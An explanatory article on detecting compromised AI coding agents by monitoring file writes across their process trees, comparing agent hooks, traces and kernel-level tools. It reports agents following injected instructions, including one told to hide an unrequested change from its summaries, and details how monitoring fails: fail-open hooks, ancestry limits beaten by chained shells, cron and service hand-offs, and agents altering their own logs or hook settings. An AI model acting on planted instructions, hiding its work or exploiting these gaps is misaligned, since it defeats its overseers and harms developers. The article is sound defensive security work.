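# Monitoring file writes across an AI agent's process tree, and why it detects compromise only after the write

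## How an AI agent comes to write files, and what compromise means

Process-tree monitoring is a security technique that records what a program, and every program it starts directly or indirectly, does to the files on a computer. Since about 2025, researchers and security companies have applied it to AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running commands or editing files, and receives their results. When an agent runs a command, it starts another program, which may start more, and any of these can write a file that never appears in the agent's own logs. Monitoring at the level of the operating system can detect such a write, but usually only after it is complete, so it raises an alert without preventing the write.

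Whether a late alert is good enough depends on which file changed and which program will read it next.

### The agent loop and the tool call

OpenAI's Codex CLI, a coding agent that runs on the user's own machine, is a good example because OpenAI has published how it works in some detail. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that the agent software assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request for the software to do something. If the reply is a tool call, the software carries it out, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool call, and a single user request can involve hundreds of passes.

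The model accesses the disk only through the agent software. In Bolin's example, the model emits a short piece of text that names the "shell" tool, the command to run (`cat README.md`) and the folder to run it in. The agent software runs the command and returns the command's printed output to the model. If the command does something else and prints nothing about it, the output won't show the model that this happened.

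Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run anything its user could run from the command line, including build tools, package managers and scripts, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. It also keeps a log of each session on the user's machine, with every message, tool use and result.

A log like that leaves out much of the lower-level activity. In *AI coding agents are running on your machines*, Hernández and Lo Prete (2026) recorded a coding agent at the operating-system level for the security company Sysdig. In ten seconds the agent completed five passes through its loop, each time starting a temporary shell to run one command. The developer saw one response, while the operating system registered 64 program launches, or about 13 per pass, in a tree several levels deep. This is one session from a company that sells monitoring, so it can't be read as a typical rate.

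### Processes, and the calls that write a file

A process is a running instance of a program. On Linux, a process starts another by copying itself with a system call, a request to the kernel, which is the core of the operating system. Linux man-pages' *fork(2)*, the manual entry for that call, names the original the parent and the copy the child. The child gets its own number, called the process ID, and also carries its parent's ID. It then usually calls `execve`, which replaces the copied program with a new one. According to Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)*, the process keeps both IDs after that replacement, so it can still be linked to its parent. A process and everything it starts, directly or through others, form a process tree. The recorded chain of parents from a process back to the agent is its lineage.

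To write a file, a process first calls `open` with the file's path and a set of flags. Linux man-pages' *open(2)* lists flags to create the file if it does not exist, to add to the end of it and to empty it first. The kernel returns a file descriptor, a small number that identifies the open file in later calls. The process then calls `write` with that number and the bytes to store. A child process inherits copies of its parent's open descriptors, so it can write to a file it never opened.

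A write counts as complete here when the `write` call returns. Under the POSIX standard for Unix-like systems, any later read gets the new data. Linux man-pages' *write(2)* adds that the data may not have reached the physical disk yet, so a power cut could lose it, but other programs on the same machine can already read and act on it.

The kernel allows or denies any of this based on the process's user ID, which a child process inherits from its parent. A program four levels below the agent therefore normally has the same access to the user's files as the agent. Unless someone has restricted the agent, it has the same access as the person who launched it.

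### Two routes to compromise

Compromise here means that an attacker's instructions or code are steering the agent or a program it started. This can happen in two main ways.

An attacker can hide instructions in something the agent will read, which is called indirect prompt injection. It works because a language model receives the user's request and the text of a web page or source file through the same channel, with no firm separation between them. Hernández and Lo Prete point out that a comment in a code file or a doctored README can be enough. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) staged such an attack in *AgentSight*. They told a coding agent to download and build a C project whose README pointed to a web page containing a hidden prompt. The agent followed the prompt and sent the system's list of user accounts to an outside server, using a command disguised as a necessary build step. The same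 mechanism can also make an agent write files. *AgentSight* gives the hypothetical case of an agent that sets out to tidy some code and inserts a backdoor after reading a malicious prompt.

The other route is a malicious package, which can compromise the agent without manipulating the model. Modern software relies on packages that strangers wrote, and agents install them constantly. With npm, the standard package manager for JavaScript, a package's author can include a script that runs during installation. OpenSourceMalware's *Cybersecurity startup publishes infostealers to npm* describes how such scripts run automatically and silently, with the permissions of whoever ran the install, before the developer's code has used the package. The model may have done exactly what the user asked, so someone who reviewed every prompt and reply might find nothing wrong.

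A field test from 2026 falls somewhere between the two. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) reports on the work of an Israeli startup that scanned 6,214 company websites for `llms.txt` files, which hold documentation meant for AI systems. On 120 of the sites, about 2 percent, the files pointed to packages or domain names that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a handful of the names and published packages that only reported back when they ran. The first report from a Fortune 500 company came within an hour, and a few dozen more followed. The packages also recorded the chain of parent processes behind each install, which showed that Claude, Codex and another agent, Hermes, were involved. The vendors' own documentation misled the agents, and the danger lay in who controlled the package. I would not rely on the number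 of reports, since the test covered only a few names, but it does show that agents install such packages on real corporate machines.

By either route, the write happens under the user's ordinary permissions, so the attacker needs no stolen administrator password and no flaw in the kernel. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) compares this to the "confused deputy", an old problem in computer security in which an attacker tricks a program into misusing authority it legitimately holds. The kernel checks whether the user may write the file and allows the write because the user has permission.

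### The files an attacker wants

Most files that an agent's process tree writes, such as compiled code, caches and downloaded packages, are of no use to an attacker. The useful files are those containing instructions that some program will later read and carry out.

Several of these predate AI agents by decades, and they let an attacker turn brief access into lasting access. A shell start-up file, such as `.bashrc` in the user's home folder, holds commands that the shell runs each time it starts, so an added line runs again with every new terminal. SSH, the usual means of remote login, keeps a list of the keys it will accept for an account, and an attacker who adds a key can log in later without a password. Service definitions tell the operating system which programs to start at boot or at login.

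Agents add another group of files, those that shape the agent's own later behaviour. Chen and colleagues call a file self-state if changing it can influence the agent's future decisions, use of tools or retained knowledge, and they divide self-state into instructions, memory and configuration. Claude Code has all three. It loads a project's `CLAUDE.md` as instructions for every session, and can instead read `AGENTS.md`, which serves the same purpose for other coding agents. It saves its own notes to `MEMORY.md` and loads its first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first, when a session starts. Its settings files can list commands that it may run without asking.

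Attackers have already gone after these files:

- A malicious npm package's install script wrote a `CLAUDE.md`, a new agent command and a file that configures outside tools for the agent, according to the advisory in Vulners' *MAL-2026-5597 Malicious code in 0x2ai-demo9 (npm)* (2026).
- SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* describes a campaign across 317 npm packages that added session-start hooks, commands that the agent software runs whenever a session opens, to Claude Code and Codex. The malware then ran again with each new session.
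- In the attack that SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* documents, the attacker skipped packages altogether and planted the code in more than 120 public repositories, set to run when a developer opened the project in Claude Code, Gemini CLI or Cursor.
- A tampered release of the command-line client for Bitwarden, a password manager, put hidden text into developers' shell start-up files so that it would reach their AI assistants, as Security Boulevard's *The Butlerian Jihad* (2026) reported.

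The agent has good reasons to write much of its self-state. For example, its memory only works if the agent can update it. A rule against all writes to self-state files would therefore break the product, and an alert on every write would go off during normal work.

### Detection, prevention and recovery

Prevention stops a write before it takes effect. Detection identifies a write and raises an alert, and recovery restores the earlier contents. Process-tree monitoring is mainly a detection method.

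Current agents include some prevention and recovery measures. In its manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it edits a file or runs a shell command, which is prevention. It also takes a snapshot of a file before editing it, which allows recovery. Codex confines its shell tool in a sandbox, a set of limits on which files and network addresses a command can reach. Bolin notes that the sandbox covers only that tool, and that tools from outside servers must enforce their own limits.

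Chen and colleagues stress that the three do not form a strict sequence. For instance, an operator can restore a backup without any detector having fired. Each can also do harm. A barrier can block work the agent needs to do, a detector can react to a harmless update, and a restore can discard legitimate changes made since the backup.

Two rates describe how good a detector is. Both count runs, where a run is one execution of the agent on a task:

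- true-positive rate = attack runs that raised an alert ÷ all attack runs
- false-positive rate = harmless runs that raised an alert ÷ all harmless runs

A detector that flags every write would catch every attack but also flag every harmless write, so detection rate and false-positive rate should be considered together. The rarity of attacks also matters. If a company has 1,000 agent runs a day, one of them compromised, and its detector wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless runs, its staff get about 50 false alerts a day and at most one real one.

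Counting by run also raises the false-positive rate, because a single false alert makes the whole run a false positive. If a harmless run makes *n* writes and each has an independent chance *p* of setting off a false alert, the false-positive rate is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at one in a thousand and 500 writes, the rate is 39 percent. Real writes are not independent, so this is only an illustration, but an agent that makes many writes gives a detector many chances to raise a false alert.

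### Where the method comes from

Both halves of the method are older than AI agents. File-integrity checking records details of chosen files, typically each file's size and a hash (a short fingerprint computed from its contents), and compares them with a later record. The Advanced Intrusion Detection Environment (AIDE), which Chen and colleagues include in their tests, works this way. The comparison shows that a file changed but does not by itself show which process changed it.

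Process ancestry supplies that second piece. Endpoint security, the protection of individual laptops and servers, has long used the chain of parent processes to judge an event. For example, a shell is alarming if a web server started it but ordinary if a developer did. AgentSight, by Zheng and colleagues, was an early application of this method to AI agents. It had the kernel track the agent's descendant processes and pass on only events from them and the agent itself. Sysdig's researchers followed in 2026 with detection rules for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex, and found that many of their existing rules worked for agents without change.

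Conventional monitoring assumes that a program's code limits what the program will do, so a departure from its usual pattern is informative. This assumption carries over less well to agents, because an agent's behaviour depends on its prompt, which changes with every request. Hernández and Lo Prete conclude that agents resemble interactive users more than conventional programs, which makes unusual behaviour a weak signal of compromise.

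### An example with four processes

The following sections use the same invented example. A developer asks an agent to add a library to a project, and the model responds with a tool call to install the package.

| Process | Program | Started by | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Agent | The developer | Runs the install command through its shell tool |
| 101 | Shell | 100 | Starts the package installer |
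| 102 | Package installer | 101 | Downloads and unpacks the package, then starts its install script |
| 103 | Install script | 102 | Writes to the shell start-up file and to the project's `AGENTS.md` |

The package is malicious. Process 103 opens the developer's `.bashrc` for appending and adds one line that downloads and runs a program. It then opens `AGENTS.md` and adds an instruction for any agent working on the project to send a copy of its settings to an outside address. Process 103 runs under the developer's user ID, so the kernel permits both writes. The script exits, then the installer, then the shell.

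All of this might take a second or two. The next terminal the developer opens will run the new line, and the next agent session that loads `AGENTS.md` will read the new sentence as part of its instructions. The agent's log has gained two accurate entries, the install command and a result showing that it succeeded.

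## What the agent's own records show, and which writes they miss

More thorough logging by the agent's own software would not have recorded the two harmful writes in the four-process example. Agent-level monitoring records what that software reports, mainly through hooks, application traces and approval prompts. These run when the model requests an action or gets a result back, so they record the request in detail but very little of what a program does once it is running.

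### Hooks before and after a tool call

A hook is a program that the agent software runs at a fixed point in its loop. The software passes the hook a description of what is about to happen or has just happened, and at some points the hook can refuse the action. Companies write their own hooks to log or check what their agents do.

Anthropic documents two for Claude Code that bracket every ordinary tool call. `PreToolUse` runs after the model has filled in the details of the call and before the call goes ahead, and `PostToolUse` runs right after the tool completes successfully. For the install in the example, the sequence is as follows:

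1. The model requests the shell tool, with the install command as input.
2. Claude Code checks the tool's name against the hook's matcher, a filter such as "shell commands only", and starts the hook if they match.
3. The hook receives the tool's name, its input, an ID for the call and the current folder.
4. If the hook denies the call, the command never starts and the model gets the reason. If the hook returns nothing, the call still has to pass Claude Code's normal permission checks.
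5. Once the install has finished, the `PostToolUse` hook runs. It can pass a warning to the model, but the tool has already done its work.

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, offers a similar set. Cursor's *Hooks* lists what each one receives, and these are the most relevant to file writes:

| Hook | When it runs | What it receives | Can it refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `preToolUse` | Before any tool call | Tool name and input, folder, model, the agent's message about the step | Yes, and it can substitute a different input |
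| `beforeShellExecution` | Before a shell command | Full command, folder, whether a sandbox applies | Yes, or it can ask the user |
| `afterShellExecution` | After a shell command | Command, full terminal output, duration | No |
| `afterFileEdit` | After the agent edits a file | File path, old text and new text | No |

The last of these is closest to a file event, but it covers only the agent's own edits. Process 103 in the example wrote to `.bashrc` with its own system calls, so `afterFileEdit` would not run. `afterShellExecution` would run and receive everything the install printed, but that output may not include anything about the two writes. Cursor also passes on a list of modified files when a subagent (a helper agent working on part of a task) finishes, but the documentation describes these only as files the subagent modified.

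Anthropic lists one Claude Code hook event, `FileChanged`, that partly closes this gap. It runs asynchronously when a file on a watch list changes, so it doesn't delay anything. A company could put `AGENTS.md` on that list, but it would have to choose the files in advance, and the event would still come after the change.

If a hook that can refuse an action crashes or times out, Claude Code and Cursor normally let the action go ahead. In Claude Code, a hook blocks an action by exiting with code 2, while code 1, the usual Unix exit code for failure, generally lets it through. If the path in the settings is mistyped, the hook never runs. Both products have an option to block on failure (`onFailure` in Claude Code, `failClosed` in Cursor), but it is off by default.

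The largest published deployment of such hooks comes from Elastic, a company that sells search and security software. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes a script of about 280 lines that Cursor's hooks run across the company's own machines. In the two months after its rollout in May, the script recorded more than 13 million events from over 1,100 machines. It approves every action and only keeps a record, because Elastic did not want to interrupt anyone's work. File reads outnumbered shell commands about four to one, which surprised the company. The deployment shows that hook logging works at scale, but it provides little evidence about detection because Elastic doesn't report that the log caught an attack.

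### Traces and approval prompts

An application trace is a timed record of one run, divided into nested steps such as model calls and the tool calls they led to. Developers use traces to find errors and track costs, and tools such as Langfuse collect and display them. A trace can't block an action. The step for a shell command starts and ends with the command, and anything that happens in between appears only if the program itself reports it.

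In principle, some programs that an agent starts could report their own writes to the agent's trace. OpenTelemetry, a common standard for sending traces, lets a program read the destination from environment variables, which child processes normally inherit. According to Anthropic, however, Claude Code removes the OpenTelemetry exporter variables from every subprocess it starts, so even a legitimate build tool won't join the agent's trace by default. A malicious install script would have no reason to report its writes anyway.

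An approval prompt shows a person the command the agent wants to run or the edit it wants to make, and the person can stop it before it starts. But someone who approves an install command also approves everything the package's install script does, and none of that appears in the prompt. The agent software can't list the script's file writes in advance, because the package may not be on the machine yet.

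### Writes that leave no entry

Side effects of child processes are the largest group of missed writes. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which the company's red team built a small project that depended on a malicious library the team had written. The developer asked Codex to change a greeting. During the build, the library's code wrote an `AGENTS.md` file, which Codex read and followed, making a change the developer had not requested. The file also contained instructions to leave that change out of Codex's summaries.

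A log of Codex's tool calls would have included the build command, but it would not have shown that the library wrote the instructions Codex then followed. Those instructions looked to Codex like any other project instructions.

According to the AI-generated summary at the top of NVIDIA's post, OpenAI acknowledged the report but concluded that the attack does not significantly raise the risk beyond that of a compromised dependency. The objection is fair, because the attacker's code was already running in the project and could have edited the source files directly. Going through the agent still adds some risk, because the change then appears as the agent's own work, with a description the agent wrote. NVIDIA accepts that the attack needs a compromised dependency. It tested one staged scenario, which shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would succeed.

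Writes can also happen after the tool call returns. A shell command can start a program in the background and return at once, as developers do with a test server. The post-call hook then receives an accurate result while the program is still running. If process 103 had left a child running that edited `.bashrc` a minute later, no hook tied to the install would have run again. Anthropic warns hook authors about a similar timing problem. If a hook leaves its decision to a background process and exits, a refusal that arrives after Claude Code has stopped reading does not block the call.

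In other cases the agent's records contain an entry, but it names the wrong file. A symbolic link is an entry in a folder that points to another path, and a program that writes to the link normally changes the file at that path. Hooks and prompts that use the path from the tool call can therefore show a harmless name for a sensitive file. *GhostApproval*, published by the security company Wiz in July 2026, found that some coding assistants' approval prompts named a different file from the one written. It also found that Amazon Q Developer and Windsurf wrote before asking for approval, and that Augment never asked.

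Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed the problem. Anthropic told Wiz that the case fell outside Claude Code's threat model because the user had chosen to trust the folder and then approved the edit. Wiz argues that consent means little if the prompt names the wrong file, which seems right for any prompt meant to act as a security check. Anthropic later added that a warning about such links had shipped nine days before Wiz's report. The Hacker News notes that another company, Adversa AI, had published the same pattern in May for an overlapping set of agents, which suggests a common design weakness. The Hacker News also found no sign that anyone had used the technique in a real attack.

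### When the agent can change its own log

The agent's records can be incomplete, and a compromised agent may also be able to tamper with them. Unless a sandbox prevents it, the agent or any program it starts can change any log that the user can change. Elastic makes its hook logs readable only by their owner, which keeps out other users but not the agent. It acknowledges that on macOS the owner can alter the log before the collector sends it on.

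The hook settings have the same problem. Cursor reads project-level hooks from a file inside the project and reloads the file when it changes. An install script with the user's permissions could edit that file as easily as it edits `AGENTS.md`.

Companies can reduce this risk by moving the settings to where users can't change them. On Linux, Cursor loads company-wide hooks from `/etc/cursor`, which normally only an administrator can change. Claude Code has a switch that turns off all hooks, but it turns off the hooks an administrator has set only if an administrator uses it. Sending each log entry to another machine quickly also helps, because an attacker on the laptop has less time to alter it.

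Elastic treats missing events as a warning sign, for example when hook events stop on an active machine. That is sensible, but events also went missing during its own rollout for reasons unrelated to compromise. Cursor silently failed to run the hook script when the script's path contained a space, and hooks stayed inactive until each user restarted the editor.

Even a log that nobody can alter may contain false statements. The model writes the messages that explain the agent's steps, so an attacker who steers the model can also make those explanations misleading.

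### Tool-level and kernel-level checks on the same runs

How many violations a tool-level check misses depends on how the agent commits them. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu et al., 2026) tested this by running several kinds of check on the same recorded runs. The system, which shares its lead author with AgentSight, enforces rules inside the Linux kernel using eBPF, which runs small checked programs there when chosen events occur. It attaches labels to processes, files and network addresses, and passes the labels on whenever one affects another. A script the agent starts therefore carries the agent's label, and so does any file the script writes. When a labelled process does something a rule covers, ActPlane can report it, block it or kill the process.

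The rules came from real projects. The researchers collected `CLAUDE.md` and `AGENTS.md` files from 64 popular code repositories and found 607 rules that a monitor could check from operating-system events, such as "run the full test suite before committing". They sampled 38 of these. For each one, a coding agent that knew nothing about the systems under test produced five traces, here meaning simulated sessions of coding work:

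- two that kept to the rule, one close to its limit and one that only resembled a violation
- one that broke the rule directly, through a tool call
- one that broke it through a script, which the agent first wrote and then ran
- one that broke it through a side effect hidden in a file that looked harmless.

This gave 190 traces, of which 114 broke a rule and 76 did not. The researchers replayed each trace and let the agent continue for up to five steps, to see whether it went back to following the rule after a refusal. Three of the systems worked on tool calls. One asked a language model to judge each call, one matched text patterns as typical hooks do, and one, called FIDES, tracked the flow of information between calls. These three each detected 34 to 40 percent of the violations, while ActPlane detected 88 of the 114, or 77.2 percent.

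| System | Violations detected and then corrected (of 114) | Harmless traces wrongly stopped (of 76) |
|---|---|---|
| Model judging each call | 44 | 28 |
| Text patterns | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane | 86 | 18 |

The gap depends heavily on the mix of traces. Two thirds of the violations were indirect by design, so a check that caught every direct violation and nothing else would score 33 percent, close to what the tool-level systems achieved. All the systems did about equally well on direct violations, but the tool-level ones fell to nearly zero on indirect ones. The test is good evidence that tool-level checks miss indirect effects. It can't show what share of violations they would miss in ordinary use, because nobody knows what share of those violations is indirect.

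The results also call for caution because the researchers built the benchmark to expose the gap their system fills and used a language model to judge the outcomes. The judgments they reviewed by hand all matched their own, and a second set of models produced the same ranking. Most importantly, the traces show agents breaking project rules, not attackers taking over agents, so the detection rates don't carry over directly to compromise.

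ActPlane also missed 26 of the 114 violations, and in two more cases it detected the violation but the agent did not go back to the rule. Zheng and colleagues attribute the misses to the wording of the rules, which a language model had translated from plain English, sometimes too narrowly. When the model revised the rules for these 28 failures, 26 came out right, but this was on the same traces, not new ones. Other rules were too broad, which caused 17 of the 18 false positives. The false-positive rate was 24 percent, but the harmless traces were deliberately close to violations, so ordinary work should give a lower rate.

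A separate test of 361 workplace tasks shows what the method can't reach. Without enforcement, the agent did something unsafe in 106 of them. ActPlane stopped 78 and missed 28, which fell into three groups:

- harm done in a chat message, which leaves nothing for the operating system to record
- harmful content in a file
- changes inside a separate service, such as an upload or a database edit.

Harmful content matters most for self-state files. ActPlane can detect that a process wrote to `AGENTS.md` and check whether a rule forbids the write. It does not inspect the added text, so if the agent is allowed to update the file, a harmful update passes just as a useful one does.

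The slowdown was small. The replayed agent work ran 1.9 percent slower with 32 rules loaded, and even a build of the Linux kernel, which starts a very large number of processes, ran at most 8.4 percent slower with 100 rules.

### What agent-level records add

Tool-level checks did poorly on indirect violations, but they can use information that the kernel lacks. Of the rules that Zheng and colleagues judged checkable from system activity or file contents, 74 percent depended on the project or the current task. One of their examples forbids updating dependencies without approval. The kernel can record that a process changed the project's dependency list, but only the conversation records whether the user approved the change. Similarly, a write to `AGENTS.md` is expected if the developer asked the agent to note down a coding convention, but suspicious if the developer asked only for a new library.

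Elastic also says that ordinary endpoint tools cannot tell an agent's command from one the developer typed. This is probably too strong for tools that track process ancestry, but the hook log identifies the agent's commands directly, without any inference. Elastic says its records omit the prompt and the model's reasoning, so they don't show intent. That is partly its own choice, since its script leaves out prompts and responses to protect employees' privacy. Cursor offers hooks that receive the user's prompt and the model's reasoning text, and a company willing to store them could compare what the user asked for with what the agent did.

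The other advantage is that a `preToolUse` hook runs before the command does. If it blocks the install in the example, processes 101 to 103 never exist and there is nothing to detect or clean up. Cursor lists a partner, Endor Labs, whose product intercepts package installs and scans for malicious dependencies before they enter the project. A hook can also change the command. Cursor's example replaces `npm install` with `npm ci`, which installs only the exact versions the project has already recorded. That would keep out a malicious new release of a library the project already uses, but it would not help in the four-process example, where the developer is adding the library for the first time.

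A refusal at this level can also show the model what went wrong. ActPlane borrows this idea by passing its reasons back through the agent's hooks. The agent went back to following the rule after 97.7 percent of detected violations when it received those reasons, but after only 31.4 percent when the same kernel checks returned a generic denial.

An investigator would therefore want both kinds of record, but matching them takes some work. Cursor's hooks identify an event by conversation and, for general tool calls, by a call ID. The operating system identifies it by process ID, which the documented hook inputs do not include.

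## Following every process the agent starts

Process-tree monitoring starts from the process ID, which the agent's hooks leave out. The monitor marks the agent's process and every process descended from it. When any program on the machine writes a file, the monitor checks whether the writing process has the mark. In the four-process example, this connects process 103 to the agent regardless of what the agent's own log contains.

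### The marking algorithm

The monitor keeps a table of marked processes and updates it as the kernel reports events:

1. At the start, it adds the agent's process ID. If the agent is already running, it also adds any descendants it can find from the parent IDs of current processes.
2. At a `fork` or `clone`, it checks whether the parent is in the table. If so, it adds the child and notes the parent's ID.
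3. At an `execve`, it keeps the mark and records the name of the new program.
4. At an exit, it removes the process from the live table but keeps the entry in a history, because later events may need it to complete a chain.
5. At a file event, it looks up the process that made the change. If that process has a mark, the monitor follows the recorded parents back to the agent and attaches the lineage to the event.

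For the package install, the table changes like this:

| Event | Marked processes still running |
|---|---|
| Monitoring starts | 100 |
| 100 starts the shell | 100, 101 |
| 101 starts the package installer | 100, 101, 102 |
| 102 starts the install script | 100, 101, 102, 103 |
| 103 writes to `.bashrc` and `AGENTS.md` | No change; both events get the lineage 103, 102, 101, 100 |
| 103, 102 and 101 exit | 100 |

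If a monitor attached the mark to the program's name, it would lose the mark at `execve`, when process 103 loads the program that runs the script.

On Linux, the kernel reports a fork before the child runs its first instruction, so an eBPF program that updates the table at that moment marks the child before it can write anything. A monitor outside the kernel gets the same events through a buffer, which can overflow. One lost event can leave a whole branch of the tree unmarked. For example, if the monitor misses the fork that creates process 102, it marks neither 102 nor 103.

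### What breaks the chain

Linux reuses process numbers. If the monitor misses the exit of process 103 and the kernel later gives that number to the developer's mail program, the monitor will attribute the mail program's writes to the agent. Monitors usually prevent this by storing each process's start time with its number, or by giving each process an ID that never repeats. Elastic takes the second approach and lists a process's ancestors by these IDs.

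Threads cause a different error. A thread is one of several lines of execution inside a process, and Linux gives each thread its own ID. Node.js, which runs many npm install scripts, does its asynchronous file work on helper threads. A monitor that looks up the thread's ID may find no mark, even though the process has one. It should look up the thread group ID instead, which all threads in a process share.

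A child can also outlive its parent. The kernel then gives it a new parent, usually process 1 or another system process that has registered to adopt orphans (a "subreaper"). Suppose the install script leaves process 104 running and exits. If the monitor waits until 104 writes something before reading the parent IDs, the chain leads to the system process instead of the agent. If the monitor marked 104 at the fork, it can still trace the write to the agent, provided it keeps running after the agent has finished.

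Work handed to a service is harder to follow because the fork rule doesn't apply. If an agent runs `docker run`, the `docker` command is its descendant, but that command only sends a request to a background service that was already running. The service then starts the container, which may write to a folder it shares with the host, and neither the service nor the container descends from the agent.

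A scheduled job has the same effect with a delay. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromised agent that writes a script and an hourly entry for cron, the system's job scheduler. An hour later, cron starts a shell that runs the script and connects to the attacker. A monitor that filters by lineage, as AgentSight does, can record both writes but excludes the shell, because the shell descends from cron. Such a monitor can also record the write to `.bashrc` in the four-process example but miss what the added line later does, because that line runs in a shell that the developer's terminal program starts.

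### Snapshots miss short-lived processes

A monitor can take a snapshot of the running processes at regular intervals instead of using kernel events. This works much the same way on Windows, macOS and Linux, but it misses any process that starts and ends between two snapshots. If a process runs for time *L* and the snapshots are *T* apart, the chance that at least one snapshot includes it is about *L*/*T*, up to a maximum of 1.

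In *ExecWeave*, Wong and Chen (2026) measured this gap in their own portable collector. A test program waited a random time, then started a short-lived child, and they checked whether the collector had recorded it. They ran each combination of lifetime and interval 30 times. The third column below applies the formula to their measured lifetimes.

| Median lifetime of the child | Time between snapshots | Expected detection (*L*/*T*) | Detected, of 30 |
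|---|---|---|---|
| 16 ms | 20 ms | 82% | 18 (60%) |
| 36 ms | 50 ms | 72% | 17 (57%) |
| 61 ms | 100 ms | 61% | 21 (70%) |
| 263 ms | 500 ms | 53% | 13 (43%) |
| 16 ms | 500 ms | 3% | 0 |
| 513 ms | 500 ms | 100% | 30 (100%) |

The formula is roughly right, but it overestimates the chance of catching a child process at the shortest interval, probably because the lifetimes include time starting and cleaning up the child, and because the collector doesn't always wake on schedule. An install script that appends two lines and exits could easily finish within 16 milliseconds, so a collector with a half-second interval would almost always miss it.

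The write might still appear in the record, since ExecWeave's portable collector also receives file notifications, but these don't identify the process responsible. An investigator would learn that `.bashrc` changed during the agent's session and would have to guess whether the agent, the developer or some other program changed it.

Missing processes also make it harder to match the agent's log to operating-system events. ExecWeave can link a command in the log to a process if exactly one compatible process appears within a set time window, at most three seconds by default. If it finds several, it makes no link. But when Wong and Chen removed the true process from the test data and left one similar process, the software could link the command to the wrong process. They therefore label such links as inferred.

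The portable collector also added between 62 and 409 percent to the running time of three test jobs that made heavy use of files and child processes. The 409 percent comes from a job that normally takes less than a tenth of a second, so the time spent starting and stopping the collector dominates. The longest job, at about four seconds, still took 62 percent longer. On Linux, ExecWeave also has an option based on `strace`, a tool that follows a process and its descendants and records their system calls. That option can identify the process behind a file operation, but Wong and Chen did not include it in their controlled comparison.

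### Two Elastic rules and the same write

Recording the lineage only helps if a detection rule uses it. Elastic publishes rules for its endpoint security product, Elastic Defend, and two of them handle AI agents very differently.

Elastic's *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files* (2025) matches a successful file event if the process's name is on a list of AI tools, such as `claude`, `cursor` and `codex`, and the file is on a list of shell start-up and credential files that includes `.bashrc`. The rule misses process 103's write to `.bashrc` because the process runs under the name of the program that interprets the script, typically `node` or `sh`, and neither name is on the tool list. It would also miss the write to `AGENTS.md`, which is not on the file list.

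Adding `node` and `sh` to the tool list would not solve this, because developers use both all day without an agent. The list also needs constant upkeep. The version Elastic published in January 2026 lacked Windsurf, Zed, OpenCode and Goose, which Elastic has since added. On Linux the rule may even miss a write by the agent itself. According to the rule's description, only file-creation events are available there, and adding a line to an existing `.bashrc` does not create a file.

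In *Elastic Defend Alerts from GenAI Utility or Descendant*, Elastic (2026) uses ancestry instead:

1. The rule searches recent process events for programs that a listed AI tool started, and collects the unique ID of each such tool.
2. It takes the alerts that Elastic Defend has already raised and checks whether any of those IDs appears among the alerting process's recorded ancestors.
3. It groups the matching alerts by machine and by agent process, leaving out nine named detections.
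4. It reports a group that contains at least two different detections.

The recorded ancestors of process 103 are 102, 101 and 100. Process 100 is the agent, so the ancestry test succeeds whatever name 103 runs under. But the rule examines alerts, not ordinary file events, so the write to `.bashrc` counts only if another part of Elastic Defend has flagged it. The rule also needs more than one alert, although the first version, which Elastic published in February 2026, needed only one. Elastic doesn't explain the change, but it warns that builds and package installs can set off alerts during legitimate work, so a higher threshold should reduce false alerts.

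The name-matching rule misses the write by process 103, and the ancestry rule catches it only in combination with other detections. A rule that combined the ancestry test with the list of sensitive files would fit this case better. However, Elastic by default includes ancestor IDs only in alerts and process events. It removed them from file events in version 8.15 to reduce data volume, and restoring them requires changing an advanced setting.

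The same release cut the default number of recorded ancestors from 20 to 5. Five is enough for process 103, but an attacker could exploit the limit. If the install script started a chain of three shells, the agent would be the sixth ancestor of the last shell and would drop off the list. A mark inherited at each fork has no such limit.

The ancestry rule can also miss a match because of timing. It runs every five minutes on the last nine minutes of data, and it identifies agents mainly from the programs they started in that period. If a background process triggers alerts half an hour after the agent last ran a command, the rule may have no agent ID to compare with. A related Elastic rule, *Elastic Defend Alert from Package Manager Install Ancestry*, applies the same test to descendants of package installs, so it could detect process 103 through the installer without identifying the agent.

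To save space, Elastic also merges the fork, exec and end events of a short-lived process by default into a single event with the details from when the process terminated. If a company filters out fork events to save storage, the filter also removes these merged events, and with them the record that the process existed.

### Marks that pass through files

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, deal with the gap that cron and `.bashrc` expose by marking files as well as processes. Agent-Warden is an eBPF monitor for Linux that spreads marks by four rules:

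- Parent to child: a new process inherits its parent's mark and keeps it through `execve`.
- Process to file: when a marked process successfully writes to a regular file, the file receives the mark.
- File to reader: when an unmarked process successfully reads from a marked file, the process receives the mark.
- Child to parent: when a marked process exits, its parent receives the mark.

The file's mark is attached to its inode, the kernel's record of the file apart from its name, so the mark survives a rename. This matters because many programs save a file by writing a temporary copy and then renaming it.

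In the four-process example, process 103 would mark `.bashrc` and `AGENTS.md`. The next terminal's shell would receive the mark when it reads `.bashrc` and pass it to the program that the malicious line downloads and runs. The next agent session would receive the mark when it reads `AGENTS.md`. Both the shell and the session would receive the mark even if they didn't descend from process 100.

Cui and colleagues also express the rules as an equation. Every process and file has a value of 1 if it is marked and 0 if not, and the row vector τ holds all these values. A matrix *C* describes each event, with a single 1 in the row of the source and the column of the target. After the event,

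τ(*t*+1) = τ(*t*) ∨ (τ(*t*) ⊗ *C*(*t*))

where ∨ means "or" and ⊗ is matrix multiplication with "and" in place of multiplication and "or" in place of addition. Because *C* has only one non-zero entry, all this does is mark the target if the source has a mark. For a write, the source is the process and the target is the file; for a read, it is the other way round. The monitor never has to build the matrix, since each event needs only a lookup and an update.

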